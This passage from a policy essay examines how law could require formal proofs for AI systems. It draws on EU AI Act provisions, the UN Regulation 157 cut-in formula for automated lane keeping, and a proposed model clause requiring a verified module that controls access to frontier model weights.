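The 2026 amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law. A cybersecurity specification under the AI Act that required a proof about access control, for example, would have no effect on such a system unless the rules under the Cyber Resilience Act also required one.

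Article 41 also covers the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including the duty in Article 55 to protect the most powerful models with "adequate" cybersecurity. A specification on access to model weights would fall under that duty.

### Approval rules, statutes, contracts and courts

Sector rules have more force because a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a product. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to vehicles. Technical rules for vehicles come largely from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU brings UN vehicle regulations into its own approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law. The Commission can also write approval rules itself, as it did for fully automated vehicles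 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

In the United States, Congress could require proofs about particular components before a frontier model is licensed, or let an agency choose the components. The FRONTIER Act might allow the second approach, but it is far from becoming law. States have been much more active. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. A state could therefore act first, although both leading federal proposals would largely override state laws on frontier models.

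A public buyer can require formal verification in a contract without waiting for any of this. A health service that rents a language model could require a proof that one hospital's messages never reach another hospital's session. Under EU procurement law, the health service would generally have to accept equivalent solutions, as RATP did when it could no longer insist on the B method. The contract binds only the winning supplier, but a company that has verified its server for one customer will probably run the same software for the others.

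After an accident, courts can treat a company more favourably if it has a formal proof. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows a court to presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement. If the law required a formal proof, a court could presume that a product without one was defective. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it took a specified precaution. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists safe harbours, sector rules and courts among six tools that participants proposed.

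The wording of a safe harbour would determine which claims it protects a developer from. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights by bribing an administrator, and the developer has a valid proof that its access-control software follows the rules. The software did follow the rules, because the administrator had permission to access the weights. A safe harbour for "developers that use formal verification" would protect the company anyway. A better one would apply only to claims that the software had failed to follow the rules.

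### The cut-in rule: a formula in binding law

Some binding rules already contain mathematics, such as UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 concerns a slower vehicle that moves into the car's lane from the side. In the version that has applied since January 2023, which UNECE published, the system must avoid a collision if

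TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Here v_rel is how much faster the car is travelling than the other vehicle. TTC is the time to collision, or how long the car would take to hit the other vehicle if neither changed speed. Under the regulation, TTC is measured when the nearer front tyre of the other vehicle is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other vehicle must also keep a constant forward speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

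If the car is 10 metres per second faster, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. Multiplying by the relative speed turns this into a distance:

gap > v_rel² / 12 + 0.35 × v_rel.

The first term is the distance the car gains on the other vehicle while braking at 6 m/s² until their speeds match. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is 8.33 metres. The second is the distance it gains in the 0.35 seconds before braking starts, which is 3.5 metres. The system must therefore avoid the collision if the gap is more than 11.83 metres. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the threshold is about 40 metres.

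The formula is almost a formal specification. For an idealised car that always brakes at 6 m/s² after at most 0.35 seconds, a simple proof shows that the gap never closes completely, whatever the relative speed.

A proof about a real car would also have to model the brakes and the road surface. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², a car travelling 10 m/s faster than a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead would hit it, because the car needs a gap of 13.5 metres to slow down in time. The proof would also have to assume that the cameras and radar detect the other vehicle in time, which is the hardest part to specify.

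The formula in Regulation 157 determines what the car must do, but the regulation doesn't require such a proof. The manufacturer has to satisfy a technical service, an organisation that carries out approval tests, through an audit of its safety approach and a set of driving tests.

The formula applies only at constant speed, so it doesn't cover cases where the other driver brakes while cutting in. Even then, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A rule on AI could similarly combine precise mathematics for situations regulators can define with a general standard for the rest.

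The car industry helped to write the formula. In February 2020, Germany presented its reasons for the cut-in requirements to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), a record of the meeting, shows that delegates then discussed the formula's terms using another document, which the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* attributes to OICA, the international carmakers' association. The figure of 0.35 seconds was negotiated, and a slightly larger one would have excused more collisions. The industry's involvement doesn't show that the threshold is too lenient, and carmakers have relevant expertise in braking.

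The Council of the European Union lists Regulation 157 among the many regulations that the World Forum could amend in June 2026.

### Newer driving rules rely on a safety case

On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation has similar content.

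These rules depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires this argument along with a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after sale. The January draft's general aim was that a vehicle should perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

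The rules set no overall pass mark equivalent to the cut-in formula. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft didn't prescribe "a single, bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the World Forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

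The likely reason is the size of the task. Regulation 157 originally covered a passenger car in one lane at up to 60 km/h. A driverless taxi has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and people who step out between parked cars, and a formula for each situation would make an endless rulebook. (Sidley says that even the more general draft took about ten years.)

This is a little discouraging for people who want mathematics in AI law, because vehicle regulators had a working formula and still chose a broader approach when the technology became more general. A safety case can include a proof, but it doesn't have to. For example, a manufacturer could prove that its braking logic satisfies the cut-in formula and use tests to support its claims about the cameras.

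### A model clause for access to weights

A legal requirement for formal verification would be easiest to justify for software with a narrow task and a clear hazard. The draft below covers the program that controls the release of a model's weights.

> 1. A frontier developer shall control access to its model's weights through a module that has a valid proof under this clause.
> 2. The proof shall show that, for every request and every set of access rules, the module releases the weights, or a key that decrypts them, only if a rule then in force permits it.
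> 3. The authority shall publish the formal specification and the permitted assumptions after a public consultation. A developer may propose an alternative, but must obtain approval before starting the proof.
> 4. An independent assessor shall run an approved proof checker, confirm that the proof concerns the binary in use, and review the access rules and settings.
> 5. A developer shall not install a new version without a new proof. It may install an urgent security fix immediately if it notifies the authority and supplies the proof within 30 days.
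> 6. The authority may waive the proof for up to 12 months if the developer shows that it cannot yet produce one and that other measures give equivalent protection. The authority shall publish its reasons.
> 7. A developer shall not use this proof to describe the model itself as verified.

As a formula, the property in paragraph 2 is that for every state s of the module and every request r,

release(s, r) ⇒ some rule in force in s permits r.

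For example, suppose the module saves its decisions for five minutes so that it can answer repeated requests faster. An administrator removes an employee's permission at 9:00, but the saved decision lets the employee download the weights until 9:05. Testers might never think to remove a permission mid-session. A proof must cover every state, including one with an outdated decision, so an attempted proof would fail until someone fixed the module.

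The property doesn't require the module to be useful. A module that refused every request would satisfy it, though the developer would quickly notice. A rule that let everyone in would also satisfy it and might go unnoticed for months, so paragraph 4 requires the assessor to read the rules.

Developers could probably meet this requirement now, given Amazon's work on Cedar and Google's proofs about Signal. The module must do slightly more than Cedar, which makes decisions but doesn't carry them out. Developers would have to keep the module small and have it handle one request at a time.

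In the EU, the clause could go into a harmonised standard or a common specification for Article 55 of the AI Act. A company could then offer an equivalent solution, so paragraph 6 would matter less. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make the proof compulsory.

### Does the clause survive the usual objections?

The clause names a method, although lawyers often say that a rule should set a result and leave the method open. It lets the developer choose the programming language, the design and the tool that finds the proof, but it favors a small, simple module over a sprawling one that nobody can verify. This preference is reasonable for software that protects something so valuable. The objection to naming a method would be much stronger against a clause about the model, because favoring provable systems there would currently exclude every large language model.

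The clause applies only to frontier developers, which should reassure small firms. A company that sells a CV-screening tool built on someone else's model usually doesn't hold the weights. If a regulator later extended the duty, small firms could share a verified open-source module and pay only for a review of their own settings. Article 17 of the amended AI Act already follows a similar principle for quality management. It makes the effort proportionate to a company's size but requires the same level of protection.

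False assurance is harder to prevent. Paragraph 7 bars a developer from advertising a model as verified, but a busy official may still read "formally verified" and ask no more questions. The clause should therefore add to the existing security tests, which check for stolen passwords and careless staff. Replacing those tests with it would make the weights less safe.

The objection about capture has the most evidence. A complaint to the European Ombudsman accused the Commission of a lack of transparency, openness and accountability in developing standards for the AI Act. Commission staff had told the complainant in August 2025 that they held no documents showing which organisations the drafting experts came from. If the Commission doesn't know who employs the experts drafting a standard, it will struggle to judge whether they chose an easy property.

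Paragraph 3 addresses this by requiring a public authority to publish the specification. Outsiders can then check whether someone has weakened a single line about releasing weights, but they will find it harder to judge the list of permitted assumptions. For example, if the list includes "the clock is correct", a module could pass verification even though an attacker could fool it by changing the time. The authority would need its own specialists to question such entries, as French security evaluators did with the properties that developers proposed.

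The assessor could also have a conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the companies they assess. An assessor has little room for favouritism when running a proof checker, because anyone else with the files would get the same answer, but has plenty when reviewing the assumptions and settings. The authority could reduce the problem by choosing the assessor itself and charging the developer.

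### Can a rule force the technology?

Companies often say regulators should wait until a technology is ready. The usual reply is that companies may have no reason to develop it until a rule requires it. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year. Carmakers argued that they couldn't. Officials and Congress later postponed the full standards, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

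That precedent supports the duty and paragraph 6 of the clause equally. Congress had allowed a one-year suspension if the technology wasn't available, and the deadline still pushed the industry in the right direction while it was being relaxed. A waiver that expires and requires published reasons could work similarly.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) uses a gentler method. It originally limited all automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes by itself if needed to bring the car to a safe stop. Manufacturers can still sell systems without that ability if they are limited to 60 km/h. A regulator could likewise let developers give agents access to more sensitive systems if a verified barrier controls what the agents can do, and keep tighter limits on other developers.

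Both examples depended on something officials could check. An inspector can measure exhaust emissions or watch a car change lanes. Officials could also check a proof about access control, because a proof checker either accepts or rejects it. A law requiring proof that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice would only force companies to get better at satisfying a substitute, such as a word list.

### What RAND's experts expected

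*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives supporters of compulsory rules little encouragement. In its Delphi study, 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025.

The specialists were not very optimistic about any category, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest. They considered mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought Congress or federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

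The specialists would presumably have put the model clause near the bottom, because it combines a mandatory standard with a mandatory audit. But they were judging broad categories of measures to prevent catastrophic harm, and a rule about one program is much cheaper and easier to check than a general safety standard. They also answered more than a year and a half before Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, so any doubts they had about whether companies could afford such proofs would need another look. The proofs don't bear on their doubts about Congress.

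Their preferences suggest starting with the instruments that don't need Congress. Romanosky and colleagues recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers. These would protect people who look for flaws in AI systems, and those people could test what a proof leaves out, such as the settings and the hardware. A standards body could also publish the specification from the model clause as a voluntary standard. If a developer promised in its published framework to follow that standard, California's or New York's law would require it to keep the promise.
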